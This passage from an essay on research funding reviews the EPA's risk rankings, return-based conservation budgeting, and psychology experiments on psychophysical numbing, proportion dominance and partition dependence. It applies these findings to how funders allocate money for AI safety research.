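Reilly said in 1990 that the new principles were already guiding EPA's budget decisions, but he gave no budget figures for each problem. In 1991 he pointed out that the new Clean Air Act fitted the board's priorities. This is weak evidence of influence, because President Bush had already proposed the act and it was close to passing when Reilly released the report. A voluntary program to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals is better evidence, because Reilly proposed an early version of it as a response to the board. The program aimed to cut releases by a third by the end of 1992 and by half by the end of 1995. However, it set targets for companies and didn't show that EPA had moved its own money.

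Hazardous waste, the standard example of a low-ranked problem with a large budget, was gaining resources. In the same 1990 speech, Reilly said EPA was adding 500 people to enforce Superfund, and he expected most of the growth in pollution control costs over the next decade to come from cleaning up land. Climate change was in the board's highest group, yet Driesen reports that later Congresses forbade some spending on it. By 1997, according to the National Research Council, EPA still had no regular, systematic inventory of current and emerging problems, which it would have needed to keep a ranking up to date.

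The main obstacle to following the experts' ranking was legal. EPA worked under about a dozen environmental laws, each with its own standards, and Congress set the budgets of most programs. A private foundation can move its money much more freely, so EPA's failure to follow its ranking isn't evidence that a foundation would ignore one.

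## Conservation budgets ranked by threat and by return

Conservation scientists have several times divided one budget by both rules and compared the results, which EPA never did. They have done this because they have long lists of threatened species, rough estimates of the cost of saving each one, and far too little money to save them all.

Many conservation groups set priorities by what is at stake. Some put the most threatened species first, often using the Red List, which grades species by extinction risk. Others favor *biodiversity hotspots*, regions that have many species found nowhere else and have already lost much of their habitat. Mittermeier, Turner and colleagues (2011), in *The Critical Role of Hotspots*, count 35 of these and want money to go to "those regions that need it most". But a region that badly needs money can still be a poor place to spend it. Researchers quoted by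 the University of Queensland (2008) considered coastal California and the French Riviera, both then on the official list, too expensive. They thought Madagascar and the Horn of Africa offered a much better return.

The alternative is to rank projects by expected return:

expected return = benefit × probability of success ÷ cost

### Thirty-two projects in New Zealand

Joseph et al. (2009), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources among Threatened Species*, ranked 32 projects for New Zealand's threatened species in five ways: by threat status alone, species value alone, cost alone, expected return, and expected return weighted by species value. The same budget funded 16 projects when they were ranked by expected return and 11 when they were ranked by weighted return. Ranking by threat or value alone was inefficient and covered fewer species.

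Two invented species illustrate the formula. The benefit is a species' chance of surviving for 100 years with a successful project, minus its chance without one.

| | Parrot (critically endangered) | Shrub (endangered) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving with a successful project | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of surviving without it | 5% | 30% |
| Benefit | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Probability that the project succeeds | 0.5 | 0.8 |
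| Cost | $9M | $0.26M |
| Expected species saved | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Expected species saved per $1M | 0.05 | 2 |

A threat ranking puts the parrot first, while the formula gives the shrub a score 40 times higher. The parrot's $9 million could pay for 34 projects like the shrub's, which would save about 18 species on average. The formula assigns the parrot a larger benefit because it is in greater danger, but not enough to offset a cost 35 times higher.

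In Alberta, recovery efforts have focused on the caribou herds at greatest risk, which tend to live on land with valuable resources. *Selection of Reserves for Woodland Caribou Using an Optimization Approach* reports that protecting the range of the fastest-declining herd would cost 8.2 times as much as an entire network of reserves chosen by optimization.

### The same $100 million a year in 39 regions

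Underwood, Shaw and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Biodiversity when Money Matters*, simulated spending $100 million a year for 20 years on land in the world's 39 Mediterranean-type regions. Under the return rule, each year's money went wherever it would protect the most additional species. The other three rules divided the money among the regions in proportion to their scores.

| Rule | Plants and vertebrates protected | Distinct vertebrates protected |
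|---|---|---|
| Return on the next dollar | 2,524 | 69 |
| Habitat lost relative to habitat protected | 1,910 | 23 |
| Number of vertebrates found nowhere else | 1,705 | 45 |
| Random | 1,571 | 27 |
| Threatened species per dollar of land cost | 1,495 | 43 |

(The middle column can count a species more than once if it lives in several regions. The last column counts each species once, and for that column the return rule aimed at distinct vertebrates.)

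The second and third rules resemble the two halves of the hotspot idea. The return rule protected 32% more species than one of them and 48% more than the other. The rule in the bottom row included cost but did worse than random spending on the first measure. It did not account for how much land each region had already protected, so it missed places where the next dollar would add the most species.

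Spending was also concentrated in 12 regions under the return rule but spread across most of the 39 under the alternatives, so part of the return rule's lead may come from concentration rather than better scores. Underwood and colleagues used the same model to choose the land and to count the species saved, and assumed that every purchase worked. Their estimate is probably too high, like Tengs and Graham's estimate for life-saving measures.

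The portfolios differed a lot. Under the return rule, California and Mexico received nothing in the first 20 years, although the region is famous for its unusual species. *Conserving Biodiversity Efficiently* (Wilson, Underwood and colleagues, 2007) covered 17 of the regions and included spending on specific actions as well as land. Its ranking of regions by funding had a correlation of only 0.39 with a ranking by vertebrate species per unit area, which could easily be chance with so few regions. Central Chile had the fewest vertebrate species for its area but received the fourth-largest allocation. However, Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that very few conservationists rank places by species counts alone, so a real agency would probably gain less by switching than these comparisons suggest.

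Under the return rule, an expensive action can rank above a cheaper one. On Australia's Swan Coastal Plain, treating a soil-borne plant disease costs about 72 times as much per square kilometer as controlling foxes and other invasive predators. But the first $2 million spent on the disease could protect 49 species, compared with four for predator control.

### What happened when governments adopted it

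*Trading off persistence targets with numbers of species* (Di Fonzo et al., 2015) reports that New Zealand's Department of Conservation has applied the method. New South Wales, Australia, followed in 2013 with a program called Saving our Species. Before that, the state had tended to allocate spending by threat status.

*A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment* (Brazill-Boast, Williams and colleagues, 2018) describes how the state consulted 262 experts and priced projects for 368 species. Staff gave the experts starting estimates of each species' chance of surviving for a century without help: 5% if it was critically endangered, 30% if endangered and 90% if vulnerable. For every action in a project, the experts estimated the chances that managers could carry it out, that it would control the threat, and that the species would respond. The software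 multiplied all of these estimates to get the project's probability of success.

The first 100 species on the resulting list would cost about A$4,800 each per year, and the last 68 about A$72,000 each. The state could therefore pay for 300 of the 368 projects with half the money needed for all of them.

It planned complete projects for more than 300 species in 2017–2021, whereas only 49 species had received all their priority actions in 2007–2011. But the government had committed A$100 million over five years, roughly twice the estimated cost of all 368 projects, although the money had to cover other species too. The order of the list may therefore have mattered less than the size of the budget. Brazill-Boast and colleagues admit that the extra money makes the method's effect hard to assess.

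Staff didn't follow the ranking mechanically either. They kept funding projects that fell in rank, because species need time to respond and stopping early can waste local knowledge and goodwill.

The state's *Saving our Species program review 2016–21* reported that more species were being managed effectively. But the NSW Audit Office's *Threatened species and ecological communities* found that the responsible department did no conservation work for 69% of the state's threatened species and ecological communities in 2022–23, including some high-priority species. According to AAP's *NSW did nothing in a year to help most at risk species*, the number under active management had fallen by 19% since 2018–19, and the program's funding had dropped by 25% in 2021–22. Hugh Possingham, who helped design the method, responded in the Biodiversity Council's *Damning audit of NSW threatened species programs*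 that the framework was world-class but the funding fell far short.

### When cheap species crowd out irreplaceable ones

A formula that divides by cost can fill a portfolio with species that are cheap to protect. In New South Wales, the most expensive project cost about 1,400 times as much as the cheapest, while benefits varied only 19-fold. A project's score depended strongly on its cost but was not significantly related to its benefit or its probability of success. Only three of the 47 animals reached the top band of 80 species, compared with about nine expected by chance, and most of the other species in that band were plants.

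Defenders reply that a funder can give irreplaceable species more weight. A species with no close living relatives, for example, represents more evolutionary history than one with dozens. In New Zealand, adding weights for species value reduced the number of funded projects from 16 to 11. Assuming projects on the two lists have similar benefits and chances of success, the weighting is worthwhile only if the 11 species are worth at least 45% more on average. The formula can't be used to determine whether they are, but it does show how many fewer projects are funded as a result. New South Wales left out weights for distinctiveness because it wanted to secure as many species as possible.

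*The price of conserving avian phylogenetic diversity* ranked 206 birds by how much evolutionary history a project could be expected to save, then again by how much it would save per dollar. The California condor fell from 6th to 125th, while the blue-crowned laughingthrush rose from 115th to 12th because saving it would cost about a thousandth as much as saving the condor. The two rankings agreed broadly across all 206 birds but not significantly in the top 20, which matters most to a funder with a small budget. Even a large extra weight may not be enough to move the condor back up, so a funder determined to save it would have to give it an enormous one or set aside money outside the ranking.

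### Weak cost data

Underwood and colleagues estimated land prices with an equation fitted to 139 conservation programs around the world. New South Wales allowed for errors of 30% in most of its cost estimates, and for some projects it allowed for a true cost of double the estimate. When Brazill-Boast and colleagues also included uncertainty about benefits and success, the plausible range for a project's rank averaged 60 places. The state therefore sorted projects into five bands instead of relying on exact ranks.

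It also counted each project's full cost, even if volunteers or other programs were already covering part of it. The agency needs to know what its own money would add, so counting the full cost makes a project with outside support look worse than it is.

Rough cost estimates can still be very useful when true costs vary a thousandfold. They may even reduce disagreement about values. Bode, Wilson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-effective global conservation spending is robust to taxonomic group*, found that two-thirds of funding went to the same regions whichever group of species they tried to protect, compared with one-fifth when they ignored cost and threat. *Factoring economic costs into conservation planning may not improve agreement over priorities* disputes that this holds in general.

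### Species that looked doomed

In 1974, only four Mauritius kestrels remained in the wild. Five years later, the ecologist Norman Myers suggested that conservationists might abandon the bird to its "all-but inevitable fate" and use the money for species with better prospects. Others kept working to save it, and by the late 1990s there were at least 350. The population has since fallen to under 250.

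Other species besides the kestrel have recovered from very small populations. *Inevitable fates?* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026) examined 141 bird and mammal species whose wild populations had fallen below 50 at some point since 1950. Of the 51 that received direct help, such as predator control or captive breeding, 61% recovered to at least 100 individuals, compared with 2% of the other 90. Conservationists may have chosen the easier cases, so the gap probably overstates what help would do for the rest. The recovery rates also don't show whether the same money could have saved more species elsewhere. But they are good evidence against giving a species a tiny chance of recovery just because few individuals are left. If experts had put the kestrel's chances at 1% when they were 50%, its score would have been 50 times too low, and the resulting lack of funding might have caused the extinction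 they predicted.

Wiedenfeld, Alberts and colleagues (2021), in *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage*, object to treating the budget as fixed. They cite estimates that the world spent about $21.5 billion a year on conservation and needed to spend $76.1 billion, a tiny fraction of the global economy. Publicity about a species in danger often attracts new donors, so money spent on one species isn't necessarily lost to another. They want zero extinctions to be an explicit goal.

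Wilson, Morales and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritisation to prevent extinction*, reply that a ranking can help raise money, because it shows how much more would be needed to save the species that the current budget leaves out. That amount can be very large. Scimex's *The cost of preventing extinction of Australia’s priority species* reports a cost of $15.6 billion a year for 99 Australian species, and the researchers judged that some of them, including many frogs, could not recover however much was spent.

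### From species to research projects

Pricing whole projects would also work well for research. New South Wales estimated what it would take to secure a species and then compared complete packages, which avoids the threshold problem of dollar-by-dollar ranking. A research funder could price a computing cluster together with the work that depends on it.

The measured gains probably don't carry over to AI safety research. Ranking by return does so well in conservation largely because costs vary enormously and planners can estimate them fairly well. A research funder usually knows what a grant will cost, but the benefit and the probability of success are much harder to estimate. Conservationists struggle with these too. Wilson and colleagues had no data on how often the actions in their 2007 study worked, so they assumed that every action would succeed. A research funder who did the same would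 ignore most of the difference between promising and hopeless projects.

Multiplying probabilities can also penalize detailed plans. Suppose a project has ten actions, and each has a 90% chance of passing each of the three tests that New South Wales used. The project's probability of success is then 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This estimate is right if every action is essential and the risks are independent, but too low if some actions back up others. A research team that listed every step of its plan could score far below a team that described the same work in two steps.

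Scoring projects separately causes problems even in species conservation. *Prioritisation to prevent extinction* gives the example of foxes and rabbits in Australia, where controlling only the rabbits can lead foxes to eat more native animals, and controlling only the foxes can leave more rabbits to compete with native plant-eaters. Separate scoring also counts species more than once if they live in several regions. When Underwood and colleagues counted each vertebrate species only once, Corsica's share of the budget fell from 8% to 0.1%, and central Chile's rose from nothing to about a third.

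Research projects also depend on each other because the result of one can change the estimated value of another. Suppose two $1 million projects try different ways of detecting hidden goals in AI models, and both rely on the same untested assumption. Each has a 40% chance of working if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. A $100,000 experiment could determine whether the assumption is true. The experiment wouldn't detect any hidden goals itself, so its score under the formula would be zero. But if there is a 50% chance that the assumption is false, the experiment has a 50% chance of saving the funder $2 million.

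## Experiments on saving the same lives from larger problems

Under the conservation formula, a project that saves one species gets the same score whether ten other species are in danger or ten thousand. In several experiments, however, psychologists changed only the stated size of the problem, and many people valued saving the same number of lives less when the problem was larger. This could matter for outcome-level framing, since a funder who ranks by the size of outcomes starts by describing how big each problem is.

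Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, called the effect *psychophysical numbing*, by analogy with the senses. In some studies of vision, perceived brightness grows with the square root of intensity, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. If people feel the badness of deaths in the same way, saving 4,500 people out of *N* feels worth √*N* − √(*N* − 4,500), which is 24.3 when 11,000 people are at risk and 4.5 when 250,000 are. Saving the same number of lives would then seem more than five times as valuable in the smaller group. A broader term, *proportion dominance*, covers any tendency to value a benefit by the share of a problem it solves rather than by its absolute size.

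### Refugee camps and a $10 million grant

In the summer of 1994, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine that they were officials in a small developing country choosing between programs that cost about the same. The students compared building better roads or creating jobs at home with providing clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera. The water would save 4,500 people in a camp of either 11,000 or 250,000. Students compared each refugee program with a domestic program, not with the other refugee program. On a scale from −6 (strong preference for the domestic program) to +6 (strong preference for the refugee program), the small camp averaged 0.45 and the large one −0.20. When the researchers asked directly where it was better to save lives, 44% of the students chose the small camp, 14% chose the large one and the rest had no preference.

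Another 162 students decided whether to send a water-purification plane to various camps. Wherever it went, the plane could provide enough clean water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day, which was 45% of a small camp's need and 2% of a large camp's. Students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59%.

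The researchers also varied the chance that the plane's equipment would work. Cutting it from 100% to 60% reduces the expected number of lives saved by 40%, but the average rating fell only from 5.67 to 5.33. Camp size, which didn't affect the number of lives saved, changed the rating more than five times as much. Funders may also give too little weight to a project's probability of success.

Ratings fell just as far for large camps that already had 93% of the clean water they needed as for large camps that had hardly any. The students could have had good reasons to avoid large camps, since a little water might start a riot in a huge, desperate crowd, or the people it saved might catch cholera again. But if those were their reasons, ratings should have fallen furthest for the large camps with hardly any clean water. The analysis also left out the 17% of students who thought the plane would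 save more people in a small camp.

In the last study, which is the closest to grantmaking, 165 students imagined chairing a foundation that funds medical institutions. Three institutions had each developed a treatment for a different disease and wanted $10 million. The students said how many lives each treatment would have to save in a year to deserve the money. They then learned how many each would actually save, and ranked the three for a single grant.

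| Deaths a year from the disease | Lives required for $10M (median) | Lives the treatment would save | Share of deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
| 160,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 290,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 7% |

The medians come from the 65% of students who required more lives for deadlier diseases. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, calculates that these students implicitly valued a life at $1,111 for the rarest disease and $100 for the most common one. Another 28% gave the same number for all three diseases. Their median was 100 lives, or $100,000 per life, so the students who ignored the size of the problem were willing to pay the most to save a life.

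Once the students saw all three results together, 60% ranked the treatments by lives saved and 16% ranked them by the share of deaths prevented. A quarter still gave the grant to the treatment that would save 10,000 people, although the same money could have saved 20,000.

### Numbing or its opposite

In *Numbing or sensitization*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the two refugee studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The table gives each effect size as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that camp size explains after setting aside the other factors.

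| Study | Original effect | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Camps compared with roads or jobs | 0.14, favoring the small camp | 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, all favoring the large camp |
| Water planes, rated camp by camp | 0.55, favoring small camps | 0.62 and 0.24, both favoring small camps |

The water-plane result replicated both times. The other result reversed in all three attempts: people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 250,000 to saving 4,500 out of 11,000. Ziano and colleagues call this *sensitization*. Slovic was still citing the original result in 2024, but it came from only 54 students and is now weak evidence, since three much larger studies contradict it. The replications didn't cover the foundation study.

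Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible reasons why a bigger problem helped in one task and hurt in the other, including how people compared the options and a wish to put their own country first. Another possibility, though only a guess, is that the two tasks made people think about different things. When the alternative is better roads, the refugees are one cause among several, and a camp of 250,000 makes that cause look more important. When people rate one plane at a time and see what percentage of the need it would meet, a large camp mostly makes the plane look inadequate.

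### Why seeing both numbers doesn't always help

The foundation study suggests that people pay more attention to the number of lives when they can compare options side by side. *Proportion Dominance* (Bartels, 2006) found that this comparison doesn't always lead people to favor the option that saves more lives. In one scenario, an antibiotic could save 225 of the 300 people at risk from anthrax in one city, or 230 of the 920 at risk in another. When 44 students saw programs like these one at a time, they gave more support to those that helped a larger share (0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.76). When they saw both together, 48% of their answers still favored the larger share, even though that option saved fewer people. They probably chose it more often than the students in the foundation study did because here it meant saving only five fewer people, instead of thousands fewer.

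Many of them would have called this a mistake. In a follow-up with 70 students, 49 rated the number of lives as more important than the proportion. Students who had favored proportions tended to admit giving them too much weight. On average, though, the students still thought proportions deserved some weight.

Proportion dominance also varies between people. Bartels found less of it among students who preferred analysis to intuition. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* links it to low scores on tests of numeracy and reflection, but only where choosing the larger proportion saves fewer lives, as when someone would rather save 10 people out of 10 than 11 out of 100.

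The effect isn't limited to matters of life and death. Bartels asked other students how large a rebate on a $20 calculator would be as attractive as $10 off a $100 jacket. The answer should be $10, but many said $2, the same percentage discount. About a third of students matched percentages in questions about money, and about two-thirds did so in a question about hours saved on a term paper.

The way people picture a group can change their answers too. In *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking in Policy Preference* (Bartels and Burnett, 2011), 30 students watched animated figures representing the people or animals at risk, which either arrived separately or marched in together. Students who saw the figures move together had a stronger preference for saving a larger share, averaging 0.56 compared with 0.34 for the others, on a scale where 1 is the strongest preference. Talking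 about the survival of humanity as a whole might have a similar effect, since it presents billions of people as one group.

### Officials and committed donors

Nearly all of these people were students or online volunteers making hypothetical choices about lives, and none was a grantmaker choosing between research projects. A few experiments have tested people closer to that position.

Fahey and colleagues showed members of health authorities the results of trials for two programs, one of which was mammography. The members were more willing to fund either program when they saw its effect as a relative reduction in risk than in other forms, such as an absolute reduction. If screening lowered deaths from 4 to 3 per 1,000 people, for example, the relative reduction would be 25% and the absolute reduction 0.1 percentage points. AI safety funders could likewise see a project that lowers the risk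 of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9% described as removing 1% of the risk or as lowering it by 0.1 percentage points.

US officials responded weakly even to differences in what programs achieved. In an experiment by Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, the elasticity of officials' valuations was 0.33, so they valued a program with twice the impact only about 26% more. The sample was 192 federal employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. Showing programs side by side, or combining several features of their impact into one number, raised the elasticity by 0.20, so that doubling the impact would raise the valuation by about 44%. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that officials who said they had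 more experience with evaluation were no more sensitive to impact. The experiment suggests that professional experience doesn't guarantee accurate judgments of impact, but it doesn't show that officials are prone to numbing, because it didn't hold the benefit fixed and change the size of the problem.

Commitment to a cause may offer more protection against numbing. In *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013) asked 181 students about rebuilding 450 breeding platforms for wood storks after a hurricane. Students who didn't consider themselves environmentalists would have given an average of $14.46 if the population was 1,100 storks and $9.49 if it was 25,000. Environmentalists would have given about the same ($18.08 and $19.00). Only 57 of the students were environmentalists, and the contrast between the two groups was statistically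 significant for volunteering but not for donations. Still, people who fund AI safety are probably more like the environmentalists, so numbing may affect them less than it affects students in general.

### How a bigger problem could get less money

Stressing the size of a problem may therefore persuade a foundation to set aside more money for the problem as a whole, but also make every project that addresses it look negligible.

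Suppose a foundation has $20 million for AI safety and receives 40 good proposals for $750,000 each. Its reviewers read about modest, specific failures in current models and approve 93% of the proposals, as the students did with planes for small camps. That is about 37 projects, more than enough to use the full budget. The next year, the board hears that AI threatens all of humanity and raises the budget to $30 million. The reviewers now see that threat described at the top of every file and approve only 59% of an equally good set of proposals, as the students did for large camps. They fund about 24 projects for $18 million, which is less than the foundation spent the year before, even though the board had made AI safety a higher priority.

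The approval rates come from students thinking about refugees, so a real foundation's rates would probably differ. But the example shows that describing the stakes is useful when the board divides money between causes, because it needs to know how large each problem is. Reviewers comparing projects within AI safety would do better to see the projects' expected benefits side by side in the same unit, such as basis points per $1 billion.

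Applicants could also exploit proportion dominance by describing their work as a share of a smaller problem. A team that would "halve successful attacks on customer-service agents" sounds much more effective than one that would "remove a ten-thousandth of the risk from AI", even if both accurately describe the same work. A reviewer who prefers the first description may believe they are considering tractability, but solving a large share of a small problem may do little good.

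### When the share is a useful clue

The plane would save the same number of people in any camp, but research often does more good when more people have the problem. A new treatment that prevents one death in ten would save 1,500 people a year from a disease that kills 15,000, and 29,000 from one that kills 290,000. A student chairing the imaginary foundation could reasonably expect $10 million to do more good if spent on the deadlier disease. But if one treatment can save 29,000 people for $10 million, the foundation should demand more from every treatment competing for the same money, including those for rare diseases.

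The share can also be a clue to tractability. If a team's first $1 million solves 30% of a problem, the funder has some reason to hope that a few million more would nearly finish it. The students didn't need this clue because they already knew how many lives each plane would save. AI safety grantmakers rarely have such a number, so it is more reasonable for them to consider the share. But they should be careful not to confuse the share with a feeling of futility. According to *Pseudoinefficacy*, people feel less good about helping some children when they think about others who can't be helped, but that feeling isn't evidence about whether the help works.

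The case for considering proportions is strongest when a problem has a threshold. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, describe two defensible ways to value lives. One counts every life equally, and the other gives more weight to each additional life at risk once the losses threaten the whole group's survival. They acknowledge that the second could in theory explain a preference for the small camp, if people thought the camp might not survive.

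AI safety may also have thresholds. Suppose a model could escape its operators' control through any of ten flaws, and would find any that remained. Fixing nine would achieve nothing until somebody fixed the tenth. A grant to fix nine flaws out of ten would then be much more promising than a grant to fix nine out of 200, because one more repair would prevent the escape. If each flaw instead caused separate accidents, fixing nine would do the same good in both cases.

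It isn't always easy to tell which kind of problem one is looking at. In 1993 a parasite in Milwaukee's water made many people ill, and the next year the city set aside $89 million for improvements that included raising the share of parasites removed from about 99% to 99.999%. The upgrade would cut the number of parasites reaching people's taps, which were the ones making them ill, by a factor of a thousand. But Bartels uses it as an example of people paying a lot for a complete solution when the absolute improvement is small.

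## Experiments on how lists of options shape budgets

When people divide a budget, they tend toward giving each listed category an equal share, so a group of options usually gets more money when the list splits it into several entries. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*. It could matter for AI safety because a funder who starts from outcomes will probably list a few large dangers, while one who starts from marginal tractability will probably list many specific projects.

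### Dividing financial aid among income brackets

Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, asked graduate students to divide a university's financial aid among new students according to family income. Half of the participants saw five brackets for incomes up to $75,000 and one for all higher incomes, while the other half saw one bracket for incomes up to $75,000 and five for higher incomes. The instructions said that the brackets were arbitrary and that any of them could get 0% or 100% of the aid.

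A review of this research by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describes an experiment in which participants divided money among families in six income brackets. Families with incomes up to $75,000 got 96% of the money when the list split them into five brackets and 48% when it put them in one. Equal shares for each bracket would have given them 83% and 17%, so participants weren't just dividing the money equally. They gave the most to the poorest bracket on both lists, but need can't explain why the same families got twice as much on one list as on the other.

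Another of the 2005 studies asked people to divide donations between one international fund and four local ones. The international fund got 21% on average when all five funds were listed separately, and 55% when the local funds were grouped under a single heading. Those figures are close to equal shares of 20% and 50%, which suggests that most people had no strong opinion about the funds.

A clear rule, such as equal shares for each person, offers some protection against the influence of how options are grouped. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe a related experiment in which people divided an estate among six grandchildren, two from one son and four from the other. Some had to divide the money between the two families before dividing it within each. Of these, 25% gave the families equal amounts, compared with 8.5% of people who divided the money directly among the grandchildren, but 67% still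 gave every grandchild the same amount.

### Six projects on two lists

Suppose a foundation has $30 million and six projects to fund. Four address AI takeover, one addresses misuse of AI, and one addresses the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. If the staff list the three dangers and split the money evenly among them, takeover gets $10 million. It gets $20 million if they list the six projects instead, even though no one's beliefs have changed.

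Real funders have opinions, so suppose the staff think takeover should get half the money and the other two dangers a quarter each, but they set a budget halfway between that split and equal shares.

| | Takeover | Misuse | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the staff believe | $15M | $7.5M | $7.5M |
| Even split across three dangers | $10M | $10M | $10M |
| Even split across six projects | $20M | $5M | $5M |
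| Halfway to even, three dangers | $12.5M | $8.75M | $8.75M |
| Halfway to even, six projects | $17.5M | $6.25M | $6.25M |

The choice of list still shifts $5 million, a sixth of the budget. Here, a list of projects leads to more money for takeover, because more people have proposed work on it, and a list of dangers leads to more for the dangers with few projects.

Either list could be the better one. If returns are logarithmic and all six projects are equally good, the best split gives each project $5 million. A foundation that divided the money evenly by danger, and then evenly within each danger, would need about 26% more money to do as much good. But if each takeover project is worth only a quarter as much as each of the others, the best split gives each danger $10 million, and a foundation that split the money evenly by project would need about 26% more. An even split can also be nearly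 ideal, as in the three-area example, where the loss was only 2%. Problems arise when staff choose the list for convenience and then base the budget on it.

People may respond differently to very long lists. When a retirement plan offers more funds than savers can manage, they put their money into a few safe choices instead of spreading it, according to research that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb cite. Someone dividing money among the 105 areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey would probably also pick only a few.

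### Managers dividing company budgets

Students dividing imaginary money may not care much about the result. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, found that companies with several lines of business leaned toward giving each business unit an equal share of the budget. In two experiments, they had experienced managers divide the capital of an invented company, and the managers' budgets also changed with how the company was organized.

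In an early version of this work, executive MBA students divided capital within a company that sold home care products in three regions, beauty products in two and health products in one. The health business got a median of 33% when the students divided the money among the three product lines, and 20% when they divided it among the six regional units. An equal split would have given it 33% and 17%.

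Real companies can have other reasons for spreading money around. Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2022), in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, surveyed 115 finance chiefs in Western Europe, many of whom said that budgets were often more even than financial criteria would suggest. The main reason they gave was that companies use budgets to send a message to people inside and outside the company. A foundation might likewise keep a weak program going to show that it still cares about the cause. Researchers can't separate this motive from a simple drift toward even budgets using company records, but they can in the experiments, where the company is invented and there is no one to reassure.

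In *The hand of corporate management in capital allocations*, Bardolet, Lovallo and Rumelt (2010) found no evidence that subsidizing the weaker businesses made them profitable more often.

### What has replicated

Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, replicated the financial aid result with 121 people at Wesleyan University. Financial aid had been a subject of protest there, and many participants received it themselves, so the researchers thought that strong opinions might weaken the effect. They got almost the same numbers as before, 94.7% and 49.4%.

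Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the 2005 studies with 607 Americans online and found smaller effects. The gap between the two groups fell from 3.5 standard deviations to 2.1 for financial aid, which is still very large, and from 1.3 to 0.4 for charities.

Later experiments did not reproduce one of the 2005 results. In the original study, participants chose five candies from three bowls, two holding one type each and the third holding two types. They seemed to spread their choices across the bowls as well as the types. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2017), in *Partition dependence in consumer choice*, repeated the task three times with 219 adults in total. People should take an average of 2.5 candies from the single-type bowls if the bowls make no difference, and 3.3 if they divide their choices evenly among the bowls. The averages were 2.50,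 2.59 and 2.49, even though the last experiment used the same candies and bowl colors as the original.

Reichelson and colleagues conclude that this task doesn't reliably produce partition dependence, but they don't dispute the effect in general. People know which candy they like, and the bowl it's in gives them no information about it. A grantmaker dividing money among unfamiliar projects under meaningful headings is much more like the financial aid participants.

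### Does experience help?

Fox and colleagues reported weaker partition dependence among people with relevant experience, so professional grantmakers might be less susceptible to it. In the study, graduate students chose three bottles of white wine from a list grouped either by grape or by region. The grouping had less influence on students who had bought more white wine in the past year.

Li found no sign of this difference, perhaps partly because of the measure of expertise. Leonardo Cohen, who reviewed the replication plan in *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (Peer Community in Registered Reports, 2022), doubted that buying a lot of wine makes someone an expert.

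Experiments on probability offer better evidence that knowledge reduces the effect without removing it. MBA students estimated the chance that a stock index would end the year at 4,000 or below. For the Jakarta index, which they knew nothing about, the median answer was 25% when this range was one of four entries and 75% when the list split it into three entries. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the answers were 25% and 50%. Members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practice this kind of estimation, also showed the effect. They put the chance that their society would grow beyond 1,000 members at 12% when this was one of five ranges, and at 27% when it was split into four of the five.

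Later research mostly supports the effect on probabilities. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated a related set of studies and found the effect for most questions but not all. FORRT's replication database entry, *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, notes that the effects were weaker than in the original studies.

The way a list divides its options can therefore distort both a budget and the estimates behind it. A forecaster who splits AI takeover into five routes but lists misuse as one entry will probably give takeover a higher total probability than a forecaster who lists each danger once.

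Splitting a criterion on a scoring form can also raise its total weight. In one study, business students choosing a job gave job security a weight of 0.30. When researchers split it into the stability of the firm and the security of one's own position, another group gave the two parts a total of 0.44 (0.20 and 0.24). Suppose a funder's form has one line each for importance, tractability and neglectedness, and reviewers weight every line equally. If someone replaces importance with severity, likelihood and extent, its share of the score rises from a third to three-fifths, and the funder moves toward ranking research by the size of outcomes without having decided to.

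### Why people follow the list

Grouping also affects people who choose only one option, so the usual explanation, that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for the differences between options, can't fully account for its effects. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein let people pick a charity to receive $10. When the list named three animal charities separately and put three environmental charities in one entry, 85% chose an animal charity. When it grouped the animal charities instead, 53% did.

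Tannenbaum and colleagues found that people treated the grouping as a clue to what others usually choose. For example, if an experienced program director gives interpretability (the study of how models work internally) four lines and cybersecurity one, a new grantmaker might reasonably infer that interpretability has more good projects. The inference fails if the director just copied the headings from an old spreadsheet.

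People also follow lists they know are arbitrary. In a second experiment by Xing and colleagues, 98 people saw both sets of income brackets side by side, and the last digit of their student number determined which set they used. Those using one set still gave families with incomes up to $75,000 an average of 93.0%, while those using the other gave them 51.7%.

### Starting from objectives

Staff can't fund a project that nobody put on the list, however they group the options. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney thinks that when most people notice a problem, they usually take the first solution they think of that would work. Keeney (2021) considers this *alternative-focused* approach "severely limiting". He recommends *value-focused thinking*, in which people first write down everything they want to achieve and then use those objectives to come up with options.

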